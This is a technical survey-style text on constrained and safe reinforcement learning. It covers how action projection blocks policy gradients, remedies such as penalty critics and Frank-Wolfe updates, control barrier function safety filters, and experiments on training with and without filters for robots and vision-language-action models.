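The critic's gradient with respect to the action gives the direction in which to change the action to raise the return, and the policy network's derivative converts that direction into a change of parameters. Projection adds to this chain a function whose derivative is zero in some directions.

### The derivative of a projection

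Write $P(u)$ for the feasible action closest to the proposal $u$. Suppose an action has two components and the constraint is $a_1+a_2\le 1$. The proposal (2, 1) exceeds the limit by 2. The shortest way back runs perpendicular to the edge and leads to (1, 0). The proposals (1.5, 0.5) and (10, 9) lie on the same perpendicular line, so they also end at (1, 0). Moving a proposal along that line doesn't change the executed action, while moving it parallel to the edge shifts the executed action by the same amount. The Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of the executed action with respect to the proposal, is therefore

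$$M=I-nn^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad n=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1).$$

Suppose the best action is (0, −1), well inside the feasible set, and the value falls with distance from that action: $Q(a)=-\tfrac12\lVert a-(0,-1)\rVert^2$. At the executed action (1, 0), the critic's gradient is (−1, −1), which points toward the best action. Multiplying it by $M$ gives (0, 0), so the policy receives no update and keeps proposing (2, 1). Lin, Hung and colleagues named this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021). They expect it to be worst early in training, when proposals are often far from the feasible set.

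The lost direction does less harm if the best feasible action lies on the edge. If instead $Q(a)=-(a_1-2)^2-4(a_2-1)^2$, the maximum is at the infeasible action (2, 1). At (1, 0) the critic's gradient is (2, 8), and $M$ turns it into (−3, 3), a step along the edge. Further steps lead to the best feasible action, (0.4, 0.6), where the value is −3.2, compared with −5 at (1, 0).

This example also shows that the feasible action nearest to the unconstrained optimum need not be the best feasible action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) therefore advises against projecting the action that Q-learning would choose without constraints, and recommends maximising $Q$ directly over the feasible set, both when acting and when computing the learning target.

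Projecting onto a corner removes more directions of movement than projecting onto an edge. With the extra constraint $a_2\ge 0$, the point (1, 0) becomes a corner, and a wedge of proposals beyond it, including (3, 0.5), projects to it. A small move from (3, 0.5) in any direction leaves the executed action at (1, 0), so the Jacobian is the zero matrix. In $m$ dimensions, $k$ independent linear constraints that hold back the executed action remove $k$ directions and leave $m-k$. Gros and colleagues write the Jacobian as $M=NN^\top$, where the columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the remaining directions, so $M$ is zero if none remain.

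Curved edges also weaken the gradient in the directions that projection does not zero out. If the feasible set is a disc of radius 1 and the policy proposes an action at distance 4 from the centre, the gradient along the edge shrinks to a quarter of its size, because moving the proposal sideways moves the executed action only a quarter as far.

The actor's update could omit $M$ and apply the critic's gradient at the executed action directly to the proposal. *SAFTER* (2026), a method for training robust controllers, includes such a variant for comparison, which executes the same projected action but replaces the projection's Jacobian with the identity matrix in the actor's update. According to Gros and colleagues, omitting $M$ generally biases the policy gradient.

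In a single state with a flat constraint, the extra component would be harmless because the projection removes it. But a network shares parameters across states, so the extra component also changes actions in other states. If the critic's gradient points out of the feasible set, it can keep pushing the proposal further outside it without changing the executed action.

### Projection in the environment or in the policy

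Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to combine the projection with a learning algorithm. In the environment design, the policy sends its proposal $u$ to an environment that executes $P(u)$, and the critic learns the value of $u$. The learning algorithm doesn't change. *FAITH* (2026) uses this design with a learned safety filter. The task policy trains with PPO through the filter, and its reward has no safety term. In the policy design, the projection is the policy's last layer. The critic learns only the values of executed actions, and the policy gradient includes the Jacobian $M$.

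Both designs suffer from action aliasing, in which many infeasible proposals lead to the same executed action and therefore have the same return. In the half-plane example, an exact critic in the environment design is flat along the ray of proposals $(1,0)+t(1,1)$ with $t\ge 0$. This critic satisfies $Q_{\text{env}}(u)=Q(P(u))$, so its gradient is $\nabla Q_{\text{env}}(u)=M\,\nabla Q(P(u))$. With exact critics, the two designs would give a deterministic policy the same gradient.

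Errors in the learned critic favour the environment design. A neural network that fits a slope inside the feasible set and a flat region outside it will usually smooth the transition, so some of the slope extends beyond the edge. This erroneous slope can lead the proposal back into the set. In the policy design, the missing directions result from the geometry of the projection, so critic error cannot restore them.

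Markgraf and colleagues illustrated both failures in a single state of a quadrotor task, using a trained critic and 50 policy updates. The best action was safe, but neither design reached it. In the environment design, the proposal settled outside the safe set. In a similar test on a navigation task, the policy design got stuck at a corner.

A filter that replaces unsafe actions with a fixed fallback loses even more information than projection does. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that whenever the filter intervenes, the executed action does not depend on the policy at all. The gradient is then zero in every direction, including those parallel to the edge of the feasible set.

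Despite these differences in learning, the best achievable return is the same in both designs. Rewards and next states depend only on the executed action. Any policy in the environment design produces some distribution over executed actions, and the policy design can use that same distribution as its policy. Conversely, a policy in the environment design can produce any distribution over safe actions by proposing those actions directly, since projection doesn't change them. Markgraf and colleagues use this to prove that the optimal value functions are equal. The proof applies to optimal policies, and gradient updates may still lead the two designs to different policies.

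### Projecting random actions

A stochastic policy can learn without the Jacobian. Projection piles up probability on the edge of the feasible set, so the executed action has no ordinary density whose logarithm the algorithm could differentiate. Gros and colleagues showed that the log-probability of the original draw works instead, if the algorithm combines it with the advantage of the executed action:

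$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid s)\,A(s,P(u))\big].$$

The proof replaces the projection with a smooth, locally invertible approximation. The density of the executed action is then the density of the originally sampled action multiplied by a factor that accounts for how the approximation stretches the action space locally. That factor doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient of the log-probability, and the formula still holds as the approximation approaches the exact projection.

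For some algorithms, the two designs are equivalent. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) trains a stochastic policy with a critic that estimates the value of states, not actions. Its advantage estimates use terms of the form $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, which are the same whether the program records $u$ or $P(u)$ as the action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs make identical updates to the policy and the critic if they start from the same parameters. Their proof covers algorithms that follow the policy gradient theorem directly, but not methods with further modifications, such as PPO.

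Action aliasing still slows learning with a stochastic policy. If the standard normal policy from the earlier example, with the feasible interval [1, 1.5], had a mean of −3 instead of 0, only about three draws in 100,000 would exceed 1. Almost every sample would be projected to the same action, 1, so the algorithm would rarely observe a difference in return to learn from.

An experiment with a robot arm shows why the update should use the action sampled before projection. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) introduced a projection layer that solves a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The layer is differentiable, but the researchers did not send gradients through it in their training runs. They trained a simulated arm with six joints to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, under 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints.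 They used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that also limits how far the policy moves in each update.

| Executed action | Actions used in the update | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Projected | Original | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Projected | Projected | Never reached | Never reached |
| Projected | Original with a violation penalty, then projected | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

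The arm never collided in the three versions that executed projected actions, but the policy did not learn the task when it was updated only on projected actions. Pham and colleagues suggest that these actions were at first too far from the policy's own proposals to represent its distribution. The log-probability formula supports this explanation. A Gaussian's gradient with respect to its mean, $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, averages to zero over the original draws, but to 1.05 over the projected actions in the earlier standard normal example. A constant error in the advantage estimates would therefore cancel over the original draws but shift the policy when the update uses projected actions.

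The fastest version made two updates per batch. The first used the original actions, with the size of the constraint violation subtracted from the reward, and the second used the projected actions with the unmodified reward. Pham and colleagues did not test the penalty without the second update, so the gain could come mostly from the penalty.

### Restoring the lost direction

Most remedies give proposals that lead to the same executed action different scores. In the environment design, the usual method is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

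$$r'=r-w\,\lVert u-P(u)\rVert^2.$$

In the half-plane example, the proposal (2, 1) now incurs a penalty of $2w$ and (1.5, 0.5) a penalty of $0.5w$, so the critic can learn a slope towards the feasible set. The critic also predicts future rewards, so it assigns lower values to actions that lead to states where further corrections are likely. Near the edge, a learned critic tends to blend the slope of the penalty outside the set with the slope of the task reward inside it. This can move the proposal across the edge, and from there the task gradient leads towards the best action.

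The penalty does not lower the best return that a deterministic policy can achieve, because the policy can avoid it by outputting $P(u)$ instead of $u$. But if the best action lies on the edge of the feasible set, a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread centred there is penalised on a large share of its samples, which pushes its mean further inside the set than the task requires.

The same reward penalty would not repair the policy design. Its task critic takes only the executed action as input, so its estimate cannot reflect how the penalty depends on the proposal, and the Jacobian still removes the perpendicular direction. One alternative is to add the weighted squared distance $w\lVert u-P(u)\rVert^2$ to the policy's loss at each sampled state, instead of to the reward. Its gradient with respect to the proposal $u$ is $2w(u-P(u))$. For the proposal (2, 1) and $w=0.5$ this is (1, 1), so minimising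 this term moves the proposal in the direction (−1, −1), which the Jacobian had removed.

This pull weakens as the proposal nears the edge. With a step size of 0.1 and $w=0.5$, each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so after 20 updates about 12% of it is left. Markgraf and colleagues note that the distance loss can push an action only as far as the edge. The loss is zero inside the set, so it doesn't keep the policy at the edge. If an update from another state moves the proposal inside, the projection's Jacobian is the identity there, so the task gradient passes through unchanged.

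Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, which brings the long-term effect of the reward penalty into the policy design. It is a second network that takes the original proposal as input and predicts the discounted sum of present and future penalties. The policy update then combines two directions for changing the proposal:

$$M\,\nabla_a Q(s,P(u))-\nabla_u Q_{\text{pen}}(s,u).$$

The first term comes from the task and passes through the projection, while the second bypasses it. In the quadrotor illustration, the penalty critic moved the policy into the interior of the safe set, whereas the distance loss moved it only to the edge.

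During training, *SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work alongside people, replaces the exact projection with a soft one that minimises the squared distance to the proposal plus $\kappa$ times the squared violation. For a single constraint of normalised scale, this removes a fraction $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ of the violation and preserves $1/(1+\kappa)$ of the gradient component perpendicular to the constraint boundary. With $\kappa=1$, the proposal (2, 1) moves to (1.5, 0.5), and a critic gradient of (−1, −1) becomes (−0.5, −0.5) instead of zero. The robot still executes the exactly projected action. A larger $\kappa$ brings the training action closer to the executed one but preserves less of the gradient.

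### Frank-Wolfe updates

Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection altogether. Their method builds on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm of 1956, which improves a feasible point by moving it towards another feasible point. For each state in a batch, it works as follows:

1. Project the proposal to get a feasible starting point $P(u)$.
2. Compute the critic's gradient $g$ at that point.
3. Find the feasible action $c$ with the largest inner product with $g$.
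4. Set a reference action $\tilde a=P(u)+\alpha\,(c-P(u))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1.
5. Change the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its output and $\tilde a$.

If the feasible set is convex, the reference action is feasible because it lies on the line segment between two feasible points. Suppose each component in the half-plane example must also lie between −2 and 2. The projected action is still (1, 0), and the critic's gradient there is (−1, −1), so $c$ is the corner (−2, −2). With $\alpha=0.1$, the reference action is (0.7, −0.2), which is inside the set and raises the value from −1 to about −0.57. Training moves the network's output from (2, 1) towards that point, so the method can reach the interior even when the policy gradient through the projection is zero.

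Lin and colleagues prove that when the policy is stored as a table with an entry for each state, each update leaves the policy at least as good as before, and the updates converge to a stationary point. The proof assumes smooth rewards and transitions, exact values and a suitable step size. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, because a change made for one state also affects others.

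The experiments compared the method with three versions of DDPG, a standard algorithm for deterministic policies. The first only projected its actions, the second also subtracted from the reward the distance that projection moved the action, and the third passed gradients through OptLayer. Each result is the average return over the final ten evaluations, with five random seeds.

| Task | Frank-Wolfe | Projection only | Projection with reward penalty | Gradient through projection |
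|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, 5 stations | −15,132 | −16,123 | −16,123 | −16,686 |
| Network traffic | 13,771 | 1,514 | 9,010 | 1,668 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | −4.76 | −11.15 | −8.66 | −7.25 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 6,513 | 2,747 | 3,065 | 1,399 |

In the bike-sharing task, Lin and colleagues measured the gradient on both sides of the projection layer. It was nonzero at the executed actions but mostly close to zero at the proposed actions, which is direct evidence that the projection blocked learning. The Frank-Wolfe policy also relied less on correction. In HalfCheetah, only 3% of its proposals broke the constraint, compared with more than 75% for versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC with projection added.

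The advantage over projection alone may partly reflect a weakness in the baselines. In a smaller bike-sharing task, Lin and colleagues report that the critics of the first two DDPG versions learned from feasible actions, while the policy updates mostly used the critics' gradients at infeasible ones. The critics had no data on infeasible actions, so their gradients there could point in any direction. A critic trained only on executed actions also cannot learn which proposals are penalized, which may be why the penalty made no difference in the larger bike-sharing task. In the environment design of Markgraf and colleagues, by contrast, the critic learns from the original proposals.

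### Comparing the two designs in practice

Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs and their remedies on four tasks. Two were balancing a pendulum and balancing a quadrotor. In the navigation task, a point mass had to get past obstacles to reach a goal, and in the energy task, the policy controlled a building's battery and heat pump. The researchers trained the policies with A2C and TD3, an improved version of DDPG with a deterministic policy. Each setting had seven training runs, and each remedy's weight $w$ could be 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2.

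The TD3 results below are mean returns (higher is better), with the best weight chosen for each remedy. The last column gives the computing time of the two repaired policy designs relative to the plain environment design.

| Task | Environment, plain | Policy, plain | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic | Relative time, repaired policy designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
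| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 5.5–5.6 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 9.0–10.5 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6–3.7 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.4–12.5 |

Without a remedy, the policy design was slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other tasks, where several runs failed to converge. Markgraf and colleagues take this as support for their view that errors in the critic lessen the problem in the environment design. The result fits that explanation, but they did not vary the critic's accuracy to test it.

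With remedies, at least one version of the policy design matched or beat the penalised environment design on every task, according to the statistical tests. The penalty critic did better than the distance loss where safety and performance were mostly aligned. In navigation, the shortest route runs close to obstacles, so the best safe action is often on the edge of the feasible set, and the distance loss was enough. The comparison somewhat favours the policy design, which had two remedies with four weights each, while the environment design had one remedy with four weights.

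In the environment design, the penalty often reduced corrections but also lowered the return. In the energy task, a penalty weight of 1 cut corrections per episode from 17 to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, the plain agent already needed almost no corrections by the end of training, and every penalty weight lowered its return. Fewer corrections alone therefore do not show that a policy has improved.

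Under A2C, the two plain designs gave identical results, as expected from the proof. Aliasing still hurt performance badly on the pendulum, where the plain agent had a return of −177 and needed about 170 corrections per episode. The best reward penalty raised the return to −24.6, and the distance loss, applied to the mean of the Gaussian, raised it to −7.1. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that penalties usually beat the distance loss under A2C, but the pendulum is a large exception. The energy task provides little evidence for comparing the two, because the A2C figures for the distance loss match the TD3 figures exactly, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

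Penalizing corrections made A2C worse in the navigation task. Without the penalty, the agent had a return of −19.5 and 57 corrections per episode. With a penalty weight of 2, the return fell to −56.1 and the number of corrections rose to 100. The penalty depends on the squared size of each correction, so many tiny corrections add little to it, which could explain the higher count.

The policy design takes extra computing time mainly because it differentiates the projection, but also because it projects the next action when computing the critic's target. The extra time was smallest in navigation, where the solver only had to check that an action lay in a given set. In the other tasks, it had to check that a set of possible next states would be safe. The environment design also solves a projection for every executed action, so it still takes more computing time than a plain policy. *Leveraging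 Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) reports that projection slows training considerably when the constraints are not convex or the action space is large.

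## How do control barrier functions limit actions, and should the filter run during training?

Projection takes the least computation when the feasible set is a half-space, because the closest feasible action then has a simple formula. A control barrier function produces such a set by turning a limit on a system's state into a linear inequality on its current action. A safety filter between the policy and the system can enforce that inequality only at deployment or during training as well.

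### The barrier condition

Control theory writes $x$ for the state and $u$ for the executed action. In a control-affine system, the state changes at the rate

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u,$$

where $f$ is the drift without any action and $g$ determines how the action moves the state. The designer picks a function $h$ that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the barrier condition in its standard form:

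$$\dot h=\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if every state has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality.

A common choice is $\alpha(h)=kh$, with a positive gain $k$. The condition then requires $\dot h+kh\ge 0$, so $h\,e^{kt}$ never decreases and $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-kt}$. A positive margin $h$ can shrink, but it cannot reach zero in finite time. The system can therefore approach the edge of the safe set, but it must slow down as the margin shrinks. Some earlier methods ruled out any approach by requiring that $h$ never decrease. If noise pushes the system outside the safe set, $h$ is negative and the condition forces it to rise.

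Write $\hat u$ for the policy's proposal. The filter executes the solution of a quadratic program:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

The filter solves this program with the state fixed, so the constraint is linear in $u$ and the program is a projection onto a half-space. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the closed-form solution to filter actions for 4,096 simulated robots in parallel without running a solver.

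For the system $\dot x=u$ with the limit $x\le 1$, the function $h=1-x$ changes at rate $-u$. With a gain of 2, the condition becomes $u\le 2(1-x)$. At $x=0.9$ the action may be at most 0.2, so the filter reduces a proposed action of 1 to 0.2. If the policy keeps proposing 1, the state follows $1-0.1e^{-2t}$ and reaches about 0.986 after one second. With a gain of 10, the filter would allow an action of 1 at $x=0.9$ and intervene only closer to the limit.

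The guarantee assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a computer holds each action for a time step $\Delta t$. In this example, each step multiplies the margin by $1-2\Delta t$, so with a step of 0.6 the system would overshoot to 1.02. A curved $h$ also introduces an approximation error. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a velocity-controlled model, the margin can then fall below zero, but only by an amount that approaches zero as the time step shrinks.

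### When barriers conflict

Suppose there is also an obstacle 0.1 behind the system, at 0.8, advancing at 0.5. The margin to it is $x-0.8$ and changes at the rate $u-0.5$. With the same gain, the second barrier requires $u-0.5\ge -0.2$, or $u\ge 0.3$. The wall still requires $u\le 0.2$, so the quadratic program has no feasible solution.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) uses an exact test for such conflicts. Constraints of the form $c_i+d_i^\top u\ge 0$ are compatible if and only if every set of nonnegative weights that makes the $d_i$ cancel gives a weighted sum of the $c_i$ that is at least zero. Here the constraints are $0.2-u\ge0$ and $-0.3+u\ge0$. Adding them cancels $u$ and leaves $-0.1$, so they conflict.

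If the obstacle stood still, the same sum would be 0.4, which is the gain times the distance between the obstacle and the wall. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that fixed upper and lower limits on several outputs never conflict if the system can steer those outputs independently. Their result does not cover limits on the action itself.

Raising the gain only postpones the conflict in the example. The two constraints are compatible as long as the gain times the gap between obstacle and wall is at least 0.5. A gain of 5 would allow an action now, but the gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1 within 0.2 seconds, after which the feasible set would be empty. If the obstacle never stops, no gain can prevent a collision.

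Even with a single barrier, actuator limits can leave no feasible action. Without the wall, $u=0.3$ would satisfy the obstacle's constraint, but a motor limited to 0.2 could not produce it. A designer can add another barrier that keeps the system away from states where this happens. That barrier may also conflict with the motor's limits, and *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) points out that the number of added constraints may grow without bound.

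### Slack variables

The usual repair adds a slack variable to each constraint, which lets the solver break the constraint at a price:

$$\min_{u,\delta_1,\delta_2}\ \tfrac12(u-1)^2+p\,(\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\le0.2+\delta_1,\quad u\ge0.3-\delta_2.$$

This program always has a solution, but it replaces the hard limits with penalties. With $p=1$ the filter executes 0.47, which satisfies the obstacle's constraint but violates the wall's by 0.27. With $p=10$ it executes 0.27. As $p$ grows, the action approaches 0.25, which violates each constraint by 0.05. No weight can remove the violation, because no action satisfies both constraints. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) makes the same observation for robots with limited deceleration, and compensates by starting from a larger safety margin.

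A squared penalty on slack also weakens constraints that the filter could have met. Without the obstacle, $u=0.2$ is feasible, yet with $p=10$ the program above gives $u=0.24$. A penalty proportional to the violation avoids this if its weight is large enough, here at least 0.8. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) adds slack only to the constraints that make the program infeasible, for example after wind and currents have pushed two unmanned boats too close together.

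Slack is safer when applied to the task than to the barrier. Ames and colleagues combine a barrier constraint with a second constraint that drives the system towards its goal, and allow slack only in the second. If the two conflict, the system gives up progress towards the goal and stays within the safety limit. This works only while some action satisfies the barrier constraint.

### Keeping a feasible action available for ever

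When the program has no solution, the filter can hand over to a fallback controller, such as an emergency brake, but in the example it is already too late to brake. An action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

A car travelling at 2 m/s that can brake at no more than 2 m/s² needs $v^2/(2b)=1$ metre to stop, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its maximum deceleration. If a wall is 0.9 metres ahead, the car can no longer avoid a crash, but a filter that checks only the next 0.1 seconds will let it continue at the same speed because it will still be 0.7 metres from the wall. The filter must therefore accept an action only if the next state also has an acceptable action, and so on without end. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility.

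One way to get it is to compute a control-invariant set, a set of states from which some action always keeps the system in the set. For the car, this is every state where the distance $d$ to the wall is at least the stopping distance. The filter then only has to check that the next state is in the set. The largest such set gives the policy the most freedom, but the standard way to compute it uses a grid over all states and becomes impractical beyond about six dimensions.

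A barrier function for the car has to include the stopping distance too. Plain distance will not do, because its rate of change is $-v$, which the current acceleration does not affect. Ames and colleagues describe a general construction: choose a fallback manoeuvre, follow it from the current state, and let $h$ be the smallest margin along the way. With full braking as the manoeuvre, $h=d-v^2/(2b)$. If $a$ is the car's acceleration, the barrier condition becomes

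$$-v\Big(1+\frac{a}{b}\Big)\ge -k\,h.$$

Full braking makes the left side zero, which satisfies the condition wherever $h\ge0$, so the feasible set is never empty there. With a gain of 1 and a speed of 2 m/s, the filter forbids acceleration at 3 metres from the wall, requires at least half the maximum braking at 2 metres, and requires full braking at 1 metre. A filter that only checks membership of the invariant set would not intervene until the car was almost 1 metre from the wall.

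Predictive safety filters use repeated planning instead of a formula for the safe set. At every step, they search for a plan of $H$ actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposed action, keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter executes the first action and plans again. A solution exists at the next step because the rest of the old plan, extended by one action from the terminal controller, remains valid. To allow for model error, this argument also needs a bound on the prediction error. The filter must solve an optimisation over many steps for each action it executes.

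Backup-based filters simulate a fixed fallback manoeuvre instead of searching over plans. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three such designs and compares the states in which each filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged.

For large systems, the set of states that a policy can keep safe may have to be learned. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict which starting conditions are feasible, meaning that some policy could stay safe from them. In a deterministic system, one safe run proves that its starting conditions are feasible, while a crash may only show that the policy was poor, so the classifier gives extra weight to the proven cases. The policy trains on conditions that look feasible but remain unsolved, along with some it has solved before. In simulated robot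 tasks, the resulting policies were safe from over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than those of the best earlier method. The classifier's guarantees assume an ideal fit to the data, so a trained network can still misjudge a state.

### Whether a filter lowers the best achievable return

Training with the filter changes the problem the policy learns to solve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) proves that this need not reduce performance in the long run. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which leaves an action unchanged if every possible next state lies in the largest control-invariant safe set, and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this condition.

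As with the two projection designs, the best return in the filtered problem equals the best return of any safe policy, because the filter never changes a safe action and makes any policy safe. By the same theorem, if training produces a policy whose return in the filtered problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, running that policy with the same filter gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

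The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the dynamics and the filter do not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. It guarantees convergence only for algorithms that already converge on every problem of this type, which deep reinforcement learning algorithms are generally not guaranteed to do. Action aliasing can still stall training before the policy gets near the optimum.

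Most barrier filters are also stricter than a perfect one. In the first example, a perfect filter would let the system move at speed 1 from position 0.9 and reach the wall after 0.1 seconds, while the barrier with a gain of 2 prevents it from ever reaching the wall. If the task rewards reaching the wall, the barrier lowers the best return that any filtered policy can achieve.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task the car drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it followed a circle as fast as possible inside square walls. They compared two approximate filters, both using a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted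 the action only if the simulated car came safely to a stop.

Across five random seeds, the rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either of the unfiltered baselines, SAC (a standard algorithm) and CPO (which limits expected cost). Both filtered policies matched or exceeded the baselines' returns, and on the circle task the policy with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a clearly higher final return. Matching or beating these imperfect baselines does not show that the policies reached the best safe return, which is unknown for these tasks. The rollout-based filter needs an accurate simulator while the car is driving, which is easier to provide in a benchmark than on a physical robot.

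### Training with the filter

A policy trained without a filter may behave badly once a filter corrects it. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round obstacle. At the obstacle's edge, the filter removes the forward part of each proposed movement, which leaves no movement at all, so the robot stops. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists such unwanted resting points and endless cycles among the side effects of barrier filters. For linear systems, tuning the controller and filter together removed stable resting points of this kind in the paper's simulated obstacle-avoidance problems.

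Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured what a learner gains from training with the filter. They trained a simulated quadrotor with PPO to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, using a predictive filter that planned 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have violated them. They changed training in three ways: they filtered every action, reduced the reward in proportion to the squared size of the correction, and resampled each starting state until the filter could find a safe plan from it.

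The table compares these agents with others trained without the filter, either with no penalty or with a fixed penalty for each violation. Returns are averages over five training runs and 100 starting states, and the maximum is 250.

| Training | Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
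| Unfiltered | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filtered | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Filtered | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filtered | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

Running the filter during training mainly makes training itself safer. The few remaining violations come from slack, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added so that the filter always had a solution. The gain in final return is much smaller: the best filtered agent beat the best unfiltered one by 2% (3.8 points), with standard deviations of about 14.

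Filtering also made learning more sample-efficient. With a weight of 1, the filtered agent needed 2.5 times fewer interactions to reach a return of 200 than the unfiltered agent without a penalty. But each step took five times as long, so the total computing time was about twice as high. The extra computation is worthwhile when interactions are hard to collect, as they are on a physical robot.

With a small correction penalty, the policy came to depend on the filter. At a penalty weight of 1, removing the filter cut the return from 214.1 to 31.2. The filter had made unsafe proposals harmless, so training did little to discourage them. At a weight of 10, removing the filter did not cause a similar drop in average return, but the drone still broke its constraints.

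The controllers were all trained in simulation, then each flew five times on a real quadrotor with the filter on. The average return was 316.1 out of 375 with filtered training. Unfiltered training gave 311.7 with a violation penalty and 263.5 without one, so the penalty alone achieved most of the improvement. The filter's bound on model error was the mean error plus three standard deviations. This was less than half the largest error measured, so the formal guarantee did not strictly apply to these flights.

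### Removing the filter after training

Some robots cannot run a filter reliably because their sensors are noisy or their computers are too slow. Yang and colleagues therefore filter only during training and add a reward term that penalises both violations of the barrier condition and the distance between proposed and corrected actions. They tested the filter and the reward term separately on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, and measured success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

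| Used in training | Success with filter at deployment | Success without filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, policies trained with only the filter did worse than those trained with neither the filter nor the reward term. Almost all of the success without the filter came from the reward term. Adding the filter to that term during training raised success by only 0.8 points, little more than chance variation across 1,000 layouts, though the gap grew to about four points when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The filter's clearer benefits were faster learning and fewer violations during training. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both parts. Without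 a filter at deployment, it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 cm high, on which a policy trained with neither part stumbled. Even so, a 7% failure rate in the simpler task shows that the filter's guarantee does not hold once the filter is removed.

### Filters on robot foundation models

Retraining with a filter is harder for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They usually learn by imitating human demonstrations, and the limits they must respect depend on where the robot operates. A filter added at deployment can enforce these limits without changing the model, but it needs information about what to avoid. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the model's attention to guide the filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies a single learned filter that accepts safety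 constraints in ordinary language, and tests how well eleven vision-language models judge whether a robot has failed.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, show how a filter used only at deployment can affect task success. They fitted ellipsoids to a robot arm's gripper and to an obstacle detected by camera, and used a barrier function to keep the two apart. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in the direct path. The table gives the share of 20 attempts that succeeded without a collision, for two models.

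| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
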